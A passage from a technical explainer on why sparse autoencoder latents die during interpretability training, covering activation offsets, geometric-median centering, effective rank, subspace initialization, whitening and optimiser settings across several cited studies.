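If the shared bias $b$ equaled $\mu$, the shift would vanish and no latent would be at a disadvantage. Stevens's guide for practitioners, *Training SAEs*, recommends starting $b$ at zero because the SAE can learn the mean. This advice is fine when the offset is small. In the synthetic runs of Simon and colleagues with $\gamma$ up to 5, $b$ reached about 99% of $\mu$ within 200,000 steps, and the dead latents recovered within a few hundred thousand.

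Larger offsets take much longer. At $\gamma = 20$, $b$ had reached only about 90% of $\mu$ after 2 million steps, or about 8 billion inputs. At $\gamma$ of 30 or more, $b$ had reached 50% to 70% of $\mu$, and between 75% and 90% of the latents were still dead.

The dead-by-TopK latents recover first. The latents that fire from the beginning point roughly along $\mu$ and fire on every input, so they quickly learn to reconstruct the offset. Their decoder vectors have length 1, so their activations have to grow until they account for the full length of $\mu$, which raises the threshold other latents must reach to enter the top $k$. Once these latents have captured the offset, their activations shrink again and the threshold drops sharply. Latents that had been stuck below it now enter the top $k$, fire, and get a gradient. At $\gamma = 20$ this happens around step 100,000.

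Simon and colleagues attribute the shrinking activations partly to $b$ taking over the representation of the mean. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the bar dropped at about the same time in their runs with a frozen $b$.

The drop also kills latents. As the activations shrink, some latents near the bar go below zero and become dead-by-ReLU. The number depends on $\gamma$, because a larger offset makes the activations larger, so they fall further. At $\gamma = 8$, the dead-by-ReLU share did not rise. At $\gamma = 14$, it rose by 15 percentage points during the drop, while the dead-by-TopK share fell by 52. At $\gamma = 20$, new deaths cancelled half of the revivals. At $\gamma = 30$, they cancelled nearly all of them: the dead-by-TopK share fell by 32 points and the dead-by-ReLU share rose by 31. The total dead share then barely changes, although about a third of the latents have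 moved from one group to the other. The near-even swap between the two groups on Stable Diffusion 3.5 is the same process in a real network.

From then on, recovery depends on $b$. A latent that has never fired still has its random encoder vector, so the ReLU formula applies to it, with $\mu$ replaced by the part of the offset that $b$ has not yet learned. At $\gamma = 20$ with 90% learned, the remaining offset ratio is 2, and the formula gives about 2% dead. At $\gamma = 30$ with 50% to 70% learned, the remaining ratio is 9 to 15, and the formula gives 32% to 39% dead. The measured dead share is much higher than that, probably because it includes the latents that died when the bar dropped.

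### Why the bias learns slowly

One of the two reasons $b$ lags behind is that a small change to a latent's encoder vector has a larger effect when the input is large. If the first dimension of the input is 1,000, changing the first entry of an encoder vector by 0.001 changes the pre-activation by 1, while the same change to $b$ changes the subtracted offset by only 0.001. Simon and colleagues confirmed this with an optimiser that moves every parameter by the same amount at each step. The latents captured the mean within a few thousand steps, whatever its length. After a million steps, $b$ had covered about 60% of the distance to a mean of length 10 and had barely moved towards a mean of length 200.

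The other reason is that the latents remove the error that $b$ would learn from. When Simon and colleagues froze all the latents, so that only $b$ could reduce the error, $b$ reached about 99% of $\mu$ within 120,000 steps. With the latents learning as usual, it reached only about 87% after a million steps.

Therefore, $\gamma$ determines how many latents start out dead, while the absolute length of the mean vector $\mu$ affects how long they stay dead. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 have almost the same $\gamma$, and the same share of latents started out dead on both. But $\mu$ has a length of about 80,000 on AlphaFold3 and about 500 on the ESM3 layer. After the same amount of training, 98% of latents were still dead on AlphaFold3, compared with 83% on ESM3.

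A rough calculation for the AlphaFold3 case shows that $b$ could not get close to the offset in 100,000 steps. The optimiser Adam moves a parameter by about the learning rate per step when the gradient keeps pointing the same way. At 0.001, the highest learning rate that Simon and colleagues tried, an entry of $b$ can travel about 100 in that time. If the offset were spread evenly over all 384 dimensions, each entry would have to travel about 4,100. So $b$ could cover at most about 2% of the distance, and less if the offset is concentrated in a few dimensions. The measured distance covered was under 0.3%.

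Dividing all the activations by a constant shortens the distance. Stevens recommends scaling the data so that the average activation has length $\sqrt{d}$, which probably makes the advice about the mean safer than on raw activations. However, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ shrink together, so $\gamma$ stays the same and just as many latents start out dead. Simon and colleagues tried rescaling each token separately to length $\sqrt{d}$. This reduced the share of dead latents on layer 24 of ESM3 from about 75% to about 20% by the end of training, but did not solve the problem on synthetic data with $\gamma = 40$.

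### Starting the bias at the centre

Setting $b$ to the mean activation $\mu$ before training fixes this. The pre-activation is then $w_i \cdot (x - \mu)$, so the offset no longer shifts it. This is called mean-centering, and it adds no computation when the SAE runs because the SAE already subtracts $b$.

The following procedure uses the settings of Simon and colleagues where they give them.

1. Collect activations from the layer in question, taking a few tokens from each of many contexts.
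2. Make a copy and normalize each token in it: subtract the average of the token's own entries, then scale the token to a fixed length. Calculate $\mu$, $\sigma$ and $\gamma$ from the copy.
3. Go back to the activations that the SAE will train on, calculate their geometric median from about 500 tokens, and set $b$ to it. Start each latent's own bias $c_i$ at zero and let $b$ go on learning.
4. Before training, run 100,000 held-out tokens through the SAE and count the latents that never fire.

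Step 2 includes normalization because tokens can differ greatly in length. Before training, when the biases are zero, doubling a token's length doubles every pre-activation and leaves their ranking unchanged, so length cannot affect which latents reach the top $k$. But a few very long tokens increase $\sigma$ more than $\mu$, which makes $\gamma$ too low. Normalization raised $\gamma$ by a median factor of only 1.1 on ESM3, but by a median factor of 5.3 on the image model DINOv3-7B, and by a factor of 16.9 on the most affected layer. Without normalization, the DINOv3-7B layers with the highest $\gamma$ appeared to have the fewest dead latents.

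Normalizing a token subtracts one number, the average of its entries, from every entry, whereas mean-centering subtracts one vector from all tokens. For example, the entries of $(1000, 1, -1)$ average 333, and subtracting that gives about $(667, -332, -334)$. Every other token with a first entry near 1,000 ends up close to the same vector, so the constant offset is still there. Gao and colleagues did both, normalizing each token in the training data and starting $b$ at the geometric median. They found that the learning rate for $b$ had little effect on quality over a very wide range. This is consistent with the finding that $b$ is the bottleneck, because their $b$ started near its final value and needed to change little.

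Centering takes very little compute, so it is worth doing whatever the value of $\gamma$. $\gamma$ is more useful for diagnosing an existing SAE. If $b$ started at zero and $\gamma$ is 15, the offset is the likely cause of a high share of dead latents, but if $\gamma$ is below 1, the cause is probably something else.

### Dead shares before and after centering

Simon and colleagues counted dead latents in untrained SAEs, with and without centering, on every layer of their 19 networks. For each network, they report the layer where centering left the most dead latents, so the right-hand column below shows the worst case for centering.

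| Network | Input | Dead, $b$ at zero | Dead, $b$ at the geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold3 | molecules | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| ESM2-650M | proteins | 91.6% | 0.0% |
| DINOv3-B | images | 86.4% | 1.0% |
| ModernBERT | text | 67.5% | 0.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | images | 61.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-2 | text | 32.7% | 0.0% |
| Pythia-410M | text | 10.3% | 0.0% |

On 14 of the 19 networks, including these seven, at most 2.3% of latents were still dead after training on the worst layer. Few latents may be dead after training even when many were dead at the start. On layer 11 of GPT-2, a third of the latents were dead at first, but GPT-2's offset is mild enough for them to recover.

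The improvement also lasts through training. On layer 24 of ESM3, where $\gamma$ is about 8, roughly 75% of latents were dead at the end of training when $b$ started at zero, but with centering the share stayed near zero throughout. On synthetic data with $\gamma = 40$, an SAE without centering did not recover within 2 million steps, while the centered one had almost no dead latents and about a tenth of the reconstruction error.

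Centering also makes the choice of learning rate matter less. In a sweep of learning rates spanning a factor of 100, on synthetic data with $\gamma = 40$, starting $b$ at zero left more than 84% of latents dead at every learning rate except the highest. With centering, fewer than 6% were dead at any learning rate.

### Geometric median or arithmetic mean

The arithmetic mean minimizes the sum of squared distances to the data. The geometric median minimizes the sum of the distances themselves, so a few extreme points influence it much less. In one dimension, it is the ordinary median. If 99 tokens have the value 1 and one token has the value 1,000, the mean is about 11 and the median is 1. Subtracting the mean moves the 99 ordinary tokens to about −10, which increases their offset from zero.

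This happens in real networks. On 15 of the 19, the mean and the geometric median nearly coincided, and it did not matter which one Simon and colleagues used. The other four had a small number of tokens with enormous activations, which made the mean vector between 1.7 and 5.5 times as long as the geometric median. On three of them, the mean also pointed in a very different direction. These are the dead shares before training, on the layer of each network where the two methods differed most:

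| Network | Layer | Arithmetic mean | No centering | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B | 3 | 91.7% | 57.6% | 0.0% |
| ModernBERT | 16 | 89.0% | 55.1% | 0.0% |
| ModernBERT-Large | 20 | 88.3% | 34.5% | 0.0% |
| DINOv3-7B | 4 | 59.0% | 87.6% | 2.3% |

On three of the four networks, centering with the arithmetic mean was worse than not centering at all. It helped on the fourth, DINOv3-7B, but still left more than half of the latents dead. Someone who tried this on one of these networks could easily conclude that the offset was not the problem.

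No simple formula gives the geometric median, but Weiszfeld's algorithm finds it quickly. Start from any estimate $m$, such as the arithmetic mean, and replace it repeatedly with a weighted average in which distant points count for less:

$$m \leftarrow \frac{\sum_j x_j / \lVert x_j - m \rVert}{\sum_j 1 / \lVert x_j - m \rVert}$$

When $m$ stops moving, it is the geometric median. If $m$ lands on a data point, the formula divides by zero. Adding a tiny constant to each distance prevents this. The geometric median stays within bounds even if almost half of the points are corrupt. Simon and colleagues got practically the same results with a trimmed mean, which leaves out the most extreme values, and with the median of each dimension. They preferred the geometric median partly because it does not require choosing how much to trim.

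### SAEs that do not subtract a bias

Some SAEs use $b$ only in the decoder. The April 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* describes such a design, with $a_i = w_i \cdot x + c_i$ and all biases starting at zero. Setting $b$ to the geometric median $m$ would improve the initial reconstruction but would not revive any latents, since $b$ does not affect the pre-activations. Subtracting $m$ from the data beforehand, or starting each $c_i$ at $-w_i \cdot m$, would have the same effect as centering.

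Anthropic nevertheless reported that fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training on its language models, measured over a window of 10 million samples. In this design, a latent that starts out dead-by-ReLU stays dead, because the only trainable parameters that affect its pre-activation are its own weights, which get no gradient. So fewer than 1% were dead-by-ReLU at the start. For this window, $C$ is about 5.2, and the formula gives less than 1% only if $\gamma$ is below about 2.2. Heavy-tailed signals would allow a somewhat higher value. Anthropic does not report the offsets of its activations, but we would expect its result if they were small.

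By January 2025, Anthropic had switched to choosing each $c_i$ from data. For an SAE with $n$ latents, it runs a sample of activations through the untrained encoder and sets each $c_i$ so that the latent fires on a fraction $10{,}000/n$ of them. About 10,000 latents then fire on each input at the start of training. A latent with a large negative shift gets a larger $c_i$, so the method corrects for the mean without calculating it. Anthropic considers this important for avoiding dead latents, though it has not tested all of its training choices separately. The target rate only makes sense for large dictionaries, because with 8,192 latents it would exceed 100%.

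Unlike centering, this method starts $b$ at zero, so the SAE has to learn to reconstruct the offset during training. Some latents may end up representing the mean instead of a concept. Simon and colleagues mention the method as related to theirs but do not compare the two.

### What mean-centering leaves unsolved

Simon and colleagues mainly studied TopK SAEs on the residual stream, the running sum that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs also benefit from centering. With JumpReLU, centering reduced the share of dead latents from 62.8% to zero on the image model DINOv2-L and from 67.7% to zero on Stable Diffusion 3.5. The share also fell to zero on AlphaFold3, but this does not count as a success because the SAE was hardly sparse, with more than 640 latents active per input instead of the intended 64.

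The language models in the study are GPT-2, two sizes of Pythia and two of ModernBERT, all with fewer than half a billion parameters. Much larger models could have larger offsets, and nobody can predict the offset from the architecture alone, because Simon and colleagues do not know why $\gamma$ differs so much between architectures. They also took each network's activations from a single dataset, which for the image models was CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images. Other data could give a different $\gamma$ for the same layer, so $\gamma$ is best measured on the SAE's own training data.

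Centering prevents only the deaths caused by the offset. A learning rate or sparsity penalty that is too high can still kill latents that were alive at the start. On Evo1, a model of DNA sequences, 73% of latents were dead before training even with $b$ set to the geometric median, because nearly all the variation in the model's activations lies along a few directions.

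## Before training: activations that vary in few directions

On the DNA model Evo1, Simon and colleagues found that centering lowered the dead share of the untrained SAE only from 96% to 73%, and about 58% of latents were still dead after training. No latent was dead-by-ReLU after centering, so all of the remaining deaths were dead-by-TopK. The cause is that 4 of Evo1's 4,096 principal components hold 99% of the variance. (Principal components are perpendicular directions, ordered so that each one captures as much of the remaining variance as a single direction can.)

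### How a few directions take over the ranking

After centering, every latent's pre-activation averages zero, and what differs between latents is how widely it varies. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the activations, $u_j$ the principal components and $\lambda_j$ the variance along each. Before training, the variance of a latent's pre-activation is

$$\mathrm{Var}(a_i) = w_i^\top \Sigma\, w_i = \sum_j \lambda_j (w_i \cdot u_j)^2$$

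If all the $\lambda_j$ are equal, every encoder vector of length 1 gives the same variance, so no latent starts with an advantage. If two of the $\lambda_j$ are much larger than the rest, the variance depends almost entirely on $w_i \cdot u_1$ and $w_i \cdot u_2$, which are random before training.

For example, suppose the activations have 102 dimensions. Each of the first two is independently +100 or −100 at random, and the other 100 follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The two strong dimensions account for 99.5% of the variance. The mean is zero, so centering changes nothing. Suppose also that an untrained SAE has 8,192 latents, $k = 64$, and encoder vectors of length 1 with typical entries of about 0.1. On any input, the pre-activations have a standard deviation of about 14 across latents, so the 64th largest is about $2.42 \times 14 = 34$. The table shows how three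 latents would do on 100,000 inputs.

| Entries in the two strong dimensions | Variance | Highest pre-activation | Reaches 34? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 801 | about 44 | yes, on a quarter of inputs |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 201 | about 24 | never |
| 0.02 and 0.01 | 6 | about 7 | never |

The weak dimensions can add at most about 4, so a latent needs at least 30 from the strong dimensions to fire. About 1.6% of latents reach 30 for each of the four sign combinations, so about 6% can fire and the other 94% are dead.

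Within one sign combination, the strong dimensions are constant and act like an offset with $\gamma = 14$. Centering can remove only one offset, and each of the four sign combinations has a different one. A plain ReLU SAE would have no dead latents here, because each pre-activation is positive on about half of the inputs.

Strong directions kill latents only if they dominate on nearly every input. If the two strong dimensions followed a normal distribution, both would be small on about 0.5% of inputs, and most latents would get into the top $k$ on at least one of them. So the variances alone aren't enough to predict exactly which latents will die. On Evo1, the median variance of live latents was 2.9 times that of dead ones, but the groups overlapped. Simon and colleagues explain that a latent with moderate variance can die if it always peaks together with a stronger one, and a latent with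 low variance can survive if it peaks when the strong ones don't.

### Effective rank

The effective rank measures how many directions the variance is spread over. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, define it for any matrix with singular values $s_1, \dots, s_Q$:

$$p_j = \frac{s_j}{\sum_m s_m}, \qquad \mathrm{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j\Big)$$

It is 1 if only one singular value is nonzero, and equals the ordinary rank if all the nonzero ones are the same size.

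The effective rank depends on which matrix it is computed from. Simon and colleagues use the covariance matrix, whose singular values are the variances $\lambda_j$. For the example above, this gives 2.1, or about 2% of the 102 dimensions. Other researchers use the matrix of centered activations, with one row per token, whose singular values are proportional to the standard deviations $\sqrt{\lambda_j}$. The same activations then have an effective rank of 13.9, or about 14%, so percentages from the two methods are not comparable.

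To calculate the covariance version:

1. Take a batch with at least as many tokens as dimensions, and normalize each token as for $\gamma$.
2. Subtract the mean, then calculate the covariance matrix and its eigenvalues $\lambda_j$.
3. Divide each eigenvalue by their sum to get $p_j$, apply the formula, and divide the result by the number of dimensions.

Simon and colleagues give about 2% as the level below which centering is not enough. On eight of their 19 networks, the worst layer after centering is below 2%. The dead shares are from before training:

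| Network | Layer | Effective rank (% of dimensions) | Dead, $b$ at zero | Dead, centered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo1 | 14 | 0.07% | 95.9% | 73.0% |
| DINOv3-7B | 1 | 0.12% | 74.6% | 23.5% |
| ESM2-3B | 1 | 1.22% | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| DINOv2-L | 1 | 1.30% | 55.8% | 2.3% |
| ESM3 | 1 | 1.44% | 98.9% | 20.8% |
| ProGen2-base | 1 | 1.44% | 59.5% | 22.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 4 | 1.80% | 61.4% | 0.0% |
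| ProGen2-Large | 1 | 1.85% | 51.0% | 0.5% |

On the other 11 networks, centering left at most 1% of latents dead. An effective rank above the 2% threshold therefore predicted few dead latents well, but three of the eight networks below it also had almost none. The threshold also comes from the same 19 networks, so it hasn't been tested independently. A low effective rank is a good reason to count the dead latents in the centered, untrained SAE, which takes one pass. The milder cases are mostly in the earliest layers, and their dead latents were easier to reduce to nearly zero during training than Evo1's.

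### When a few tokens hold the variance

Without the normalization in step 1, activations from ordinary language models can look as extreme as Evo1's. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that a single principal component held 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the language models studied. The cause is massive activations, which are huge values in a few dimensions, often on only a few tokens. Leaving out the first token of each text cut the first component's share from 97% to 4% on GPT-2 and from 97% to 3% on Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed above 99% on Qwen-2.5-7B.

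This kind of concentration kills fewer latents, probably because the dominant direction is weak on most tokens. For example, 2,962 of 3,072 latents were alive on GPT-2. But it can still kill many. When Delisle and Tan removed the first component from the SAE's input and added it back to the output, the number of live latents on Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 5,098 to 7,638 out of 14,336. They appear to count a latent as live only if its firing frequency is above about 0.09%, so some of the rest may fire rarely rather than never.

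### Attention outputs

In a transformer, each layer's attention block moves information between tokens and adds its output to the residual stream. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) found that these outputs vary in fewer directions than other activations. They collected 10 million activation vectors for each site, left out extreme outliers, subtracted the mean and calculated the effective rank from the activation matrix's singular values. The effective rank was about 60% of the number of dimensions for attention outputs, and about 90% for the residual stream and for the outputs of MLP blocks, which process each token separately.

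The language model also makes little use of the weaker directions in the attention output. On the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, keeping the top 39% of directions recovered 99% of the prediction quality lost by deleting that output. The same recovery in the residual stream required 97% of directions. Wang and colleagues trace the attention output's low rank largely to the matrix that combines the heads' outputs, because the heads write to overlapping directions. The residual stream sometimes has the lower effective rank, as on the middle layer of Qwen3-4B (990 against 1,122 for the attention output).

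They then trained TopK SAEs with 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 latents on Llama-3.1-8B, and counted latents that never fired in 10 million tokens. The dead shares for 32,768 latents were:

| Layer and site | Effective rank (of 4,096) | $k = 32$ | $k = 64$ | $k = 128$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, attention output | 2,351 | 90.3% | 75.7% | 57.0% |
| 15, attention output | 2,506 | 79.9% | 54.7% | 25.6% |
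| 23, attention output | 2,654 | 70.5% | 56.7% | 39.0% |
| 7, residual stream | 3,664 | 6.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 15, residual stream | 3,611 | 45.7% | 8.0% | 0.1% |
| 23, residual stream | 3,634 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Attention outputs had far more dead latents at every setting, but effective rank doesn't explain all of the differences. The three residual-stream layers have nearly the same effective rank, yet their shares of dead latents at $k = 32$ range from 0.3% to 45.7%. Wang and colleagues report a strong correlation between effective rank and dead latents but leave its cause unresolved. Competition for places in the top $k$ is a plausible mechanism. A constant offset in the activations may also have contributed, because their SAEs start with all biases at zero and do not subtract $b$ from the input.

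### Active Subspace Initialization

Wang and colleagues propose starting all the latents in the directions where the activations vary most. Their method, Active Subspace Initialization (ASI), has four steps:

1. Collect a batch of activations, subtract the mean and calculate the singular value decomposition.
2. Put the top $d_{\mathrm{init}}$ principal components into the columns of a matrix $V$. The default is 768 of 4,096.
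3. Draw random decoder vectors and project each onto these directions, replacing $v_i$ with $V V^\top v_i$.
4. Copy each decoder vector to the latent's encoder vector, then train as usual.

On average, a random vector in 4,096 dimensions has only 19% of its squared length in a given 768-dimensional subspace. Projecting the vector onto that subspace raises this to 100%. Training can still move the latents out of the subspace, since nothing constrains them to stay there. Any $d_{\mathrm{init}}$ from 256 to 2,048 worked well on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Projecting onto random directions made the SAE worse, so the benefit comes from which directions are used, not from using fewer of them.

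The table shows how many of the 32,768 latents are dead on attention outputs, with $k = 50$. It includes AuxK, an extra loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the residual error.

| Model and layer | Standard | AuxK | ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 7 | 25,836 (79%) | 98 | 5,308 (16%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 15 | 16,144 (49%) | 55 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 23 | 15,542 (47%) | 332 | 27 |
| Qwen3-8B, 8 | 19,048 (58%) | 4 | 7 |
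| Qwen3-8B, 26 | 16,286 (50%) | 66 | 566 (2%) |

ASI had the lowest reconstruction error on all five layers. This includes layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B, where ASI left 5,308 latents dead and AuxK left only 98. Many of the latents that AuxK keeps alive therefore seem to contribute little to reconstruction.

Wang and colleagues also tested dictionaries of 16,000 to 1 million latents. At 1 million, 87% of latents died in the standard SAE. ASI alone still left many dead, more than AuxK did. The share fell below 1% only when they combined ASI with SparseAdam, an optimiser that doesn't update a latent's weights when the latent gets no gradient.

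The SAE's error in the weak directions was about the same with and without ASI, so starting in a subspace did not appear to make it ignore everything outside that subspace. In a blinded rating of 100 latents, those from the ASI run were about as interpretable as those from the standard run.

The method has little effect on the residual stream at layer 15, where the variance is already spread across many directions. It also fails if training starts with many active latents per input and reduces the number gradually, apparently because the latents drift out of the subspace early on. Wang and colleagues suggest training on the reduced set of directions until sparsity reaches its target, then returning to the full space.

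ASI also does little to reduce dead latents on Evo1. With $d_{\mathrm{init}} = 768$, the subspace still contains the few components that dominate the ranking. Simon and colleagues got few dead latents only when $d_{\mathrm{init}}$ was 1 or 2, which initializes the whole dictionary on a line or in a plane.

### PCA whitening

Whitening changes the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. It expresses each activation in terms of the principal components and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation:

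$$y_j = \frac{u_j \cdot (x - \mu)}{\sqrt{\lambda_j + \varepsilon}}$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by nearly zero. Apart from the effect of $\varepsilon$, the covariance matrix of $y$ is the identity, so every encoder vector of length 1 gives a pre-activation variance of 1. Simon and colleagues found no dead latents in untrained SAEs on whitened activations for any of the 19 layers they report, including Evo1's.

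Partial whitening can be enough to eliminate dead latents. In tests on Evo1, each variance $\lambda_j$ was replaced with $\lambda_j^{1-\alpha}$, where $\alpha = 0$ is centering alone and $\alpha = 1$ is full whitening. The dead share reached zero at an $\alpha$ of about 0.6, which would reduce a variance ratio of 10,000 to about 40. Rescaling each original dimension to unit variance lowered the dead share only from 73% to 49%, because it leaves the correlations between dimensions in place.

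However, whitening can change what the SAE learns to reconstruct. If $e_j$ is the error along component $j$ in the original units and $\lambda_j$ is the variance along that component, the squared error on whitened activations is $\sum_j e_j^2 / \lambda_j$. If one direction has a thousandth of the variance of another, the same squared error along it counts a thousand times as much, even if that direction is mostly noise.

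Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, avoid this by reversing the whitening on the SAE's output before calculating the reconstruction loss. They trained SAEs with and without whitening on a middle layer of Pythia-160M and of Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 and 65,536 latents, and evaluated them on the benchmark SAEBench. Higher is better in every row:

| Measure | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
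|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Accuracy of classifiers that read one latent | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Removing a spurious correlation by ablating 20 latents | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Disrupting only the target class by ablating 20 latents | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

Reconstruction became slightly worse, and single latents became better at detecting concepts. The two ablation measures improved clearly for ReLU SAEs, but the differences for TopK SAEs were not statistically significant. Sarawatula and Klindt do not report how many latents were dead, so the gains could have come from better latents, more live ones, or both.

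### Whitening or subspace initialization

Whitening affects every step of training, while ASI changes only the starting weights, not the data or the loss. ASI is therefore less invasive for attention outputs, where many strong directions have similar variance. Whitening is better when a few directions dominate, as in Evo1, because no choice of starting subspace can make the variance of those directions equal to that of the others.

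If a single direction dominates, it can also be removed and added back afterwards. On Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan found that this reduced the error outside the first component by 37.6%, while whitening reduced it by 39.4%. But whitening raised the total error to 2.4 times that of the standard SAE, whereas removing the component lowered the total error.

Before trying any of these, it is worth checking whether a few unusual tokens, such as the first in each text, account for the concentration.

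## Training settings that kill latents

Even if every latent can fire at the start, training can kill most of them. Simon and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs on layer 37 of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, centering the activations so that no latents started out dead. They tried four L1 coefficients from 0.0001 to 0.1. The share of latents that were dead rose with the coefficient, reaching about 80% at 0.1. An L1 penalty that strong may make an SAE much sparser than anyone would want, so this result doesn't show how many latents the penalty kills at normal settings.

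### When the L1 penalty silences a latent

Let $r_i = e + z_i v_i$ be the error that would remain if latent $i$ were switched off. Because $v_i$ has length 1, $e \cdot v_i = r_i \cdot v_i - z_i$, and the derivative of the loss with respect to the latent's activation becomes

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = \lambda - 2\, r_i \cdot v_i + 2 z_i$$

Setting this to zero gives the best activation on that input:

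$$z_i^* = \max\left(0,\; r_i \cdot v_i - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)$$

The quantity $r_i \cdot v_i$ measures how much of the error left by the other latents lies along this latent's direction. The latent should fire only if this quantity is above $\lambda/2$, and then with an activation $\lambda/2$ lower than a perfect reconstruction needs. Otherwise, firing adds more to the penalty than it removes from the reconstruction error, and gradient descent lowers the activation to zero.

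In the earlier two-dimensional example, latent 2 has the decoder vector $(0, 1)$, and the other latents leave 1 unit of that direction unexplained on each input. Latent 2 settles at an activation of 0.95 with $\lambda = 0.1$ and 0.5 with $\lambda = 1$. With $\lambda = 2$ or more, its activation falls to 0 on both inputs. It then gets no gradient, so lowering $\lambda$ afterwards does not revive it.

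A latent whose decoder vector points in a useless direction dies at much lower values of $\lambda$. For such a latent, $r_i \cdot v_i$ averages about zero, so the derivative averages $\lambda + 2z_i$, which is always positive. Each firing therefore tends to lower the bias $c_i$ and turn the encoder vector away from the input that caused the firing. The latent fires more and more rarely until it stops.

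A latent that the sparsity penalty is pushing towards zero can survive if its decoder vector turns towards the reconstruction error $e$ in time. But the decoder gradient is $-2 z_i e$, so the vector learns more slowly as the activation $z_i$ shrinks, while the penalty's push stays at $\lambda$ however weakly the latent fires. This is a good reason to keep the penalty low early in training, when most decoder vectors are still random.

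L1 coefficients from different papers are often not comparable. Bricken and colleagues average the squared error over the dimensions of the activation but sum the penalty over latents. With 512 dimensions, a coefficient of 0.01 in their loss is as strong as 5.12 in the formula above. The effect of $\lambda$ also depends on the scale of the activations. If we double all the activations, $r_i \cdot v_i$ doubles and the same $\lambda$ silences fewer latents.

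### Anthropic's explanation of the ultralow cluster

The L1 mechanism also accounts for the ultralow-frequency cluster, the large group of latents that fire extremely rarely and have nearly identical encoder vectors. Anthropic's February 2024 update reports that almost all the weight in these encoder vectors is on a small number of neurons in the language model that are weakly active across the whole dataset. Useful latents have similar weights on these neurons, but also have large weights on others.

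Anthropic hypothesizes that the latents in the cluster never learned a useful decoder direction. Whenever one of them fires, the gradient lowers its activation, and over many firings its weights on most neurons shrink towards zero.

The weakly active neurons are an exception because these SAEs subtract the shared bias $b$ from the input. Suppose one of these neurons always has an activation of about 0.01 and its entry in $b$ is 0.06. The encoder then receives about −0.05 from that neuron on every token. If a latent's encoder weight on that neuron is 2, the neuron always adds −0.1 to the latent's pre-activation, which has the same effect as lowering $c_i$ by 0.1. When gradient descent makes the latent fire less, it therefore both lowers $c_i$ and increases this weight. All the useless latents receive the same constant inputs, so their encoder vectors end up pointing the same way. Because these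 latents hardly fire, their decoder vectors stay close to random.

This could explain why Nanda found the same encoder direction with two random seeds, and why a reader who re-plotted his SAE found no unusually negative biases in the cluster. The encoder weights may have lowered the latents' pre-activations as a negative bias would. How the weights reached their observed position is still a hypothesis.

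### Learning rate

Bricken and colleagues list several settings that seemed to affect the number of dead latents: a learning rate that is too high, batches that are too small, redundant data, too many training steps, and the choice of optimiser. They don't report the share of latents that died under each setting.

A high learning rate can make a latent overshoot. Adam, the optimiser in nearly all of this work, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate per step, regardless of the gradient's size. Suppose the activations have 4,096 dimensions with entries of typical size 1, and a latent's gradient comes from a single input. If every encoder weight moves against that input, the pre-activation on it falls by the learning rate times the sum of the absolute entries, which is about 3,300. The drop is 3.3 at a learning rate of 0.001 and 0.16 at 0.00005. An encoder vector of length 1 gives pre-activations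 with a standard deviation of about 1, so one step at the higher rate can stop a strongly firing latent from firing at all.

Bricken and colleagues varied the learning rate together with the number of training steps. Lower rates gave a lower loss and more useful latents when training was long enough. Reducing the rate during training brought no further improvement in their runs.

The evidence from Simon and colleagues is harder to use because their written claim conflicts with their plots. They write that on synthetic data a high learning rate alone raised the share of dead latents from near zero to over 90%, with or without centering. In their plots, described earlier, centering kept that share low at every learning rate. Their finding about activations with a large offset is more consistent. With such activations, a very high learning rate makes the threshold for entering the top $k$ drop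 more steeply once the latents have learned the offset, and more latents fall below zero in a single step.

### Batch size, repeated data and training length

Batch size matters most for rare latents. A latent that fires on one token in 100,000 fires about once every 24 steps with 4,096 tokens per batch, and once every 12 steps with the 8,192 that Bricken and colleagues used. When it does fire, its gradient nearly always comes from a single token, which may be unusual, and Adam still turns that gradient into a full-sized step. With 131,072 tokens per batch, as in most of Gao and colleagues' runs, the latent fires 1.3 times per step on average, so it gets gradients far more regularly, and the gradient from an unusual token is more likely to be averaged with others.

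Bricken and colleagues say data can be redundant because it includes too many tokens from each context or because the same dataset is used more than once. They collected about 10 billion activation vectors from 40 million contexts, shuffled them so that each batch mixed many contexts, and trained on 8 billion without repeating any. They don't explain why redundancy kills latents. Tokens from one context tend to resemble each other, so a batch drawn from few contexts has fewer independent inputs than its size suggests. With repeated data, the strongest latents may fit the same inputs more and more closely, leaving so little error that weaker latents can't reduce it enough to outweigh the penalty.

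Longer training kills more latents because useless ones get more pushes towards zero. Even a latent that fires on one token in 10 million fires about 800 times in a run of 8 billion tokens. Many of the latents that die late were already doing almost nothing, so a slow rise in the share of dead latents over a long run is less worrying than an early jump.

### Stale momentum

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight. With its usual settings, and $g$ as the current gradient, they are

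$$m \leftarrow 0.9\,m + 0.1\,g, \qquad s \leftarrow 0.999\,s + 0.001\,g^2$$

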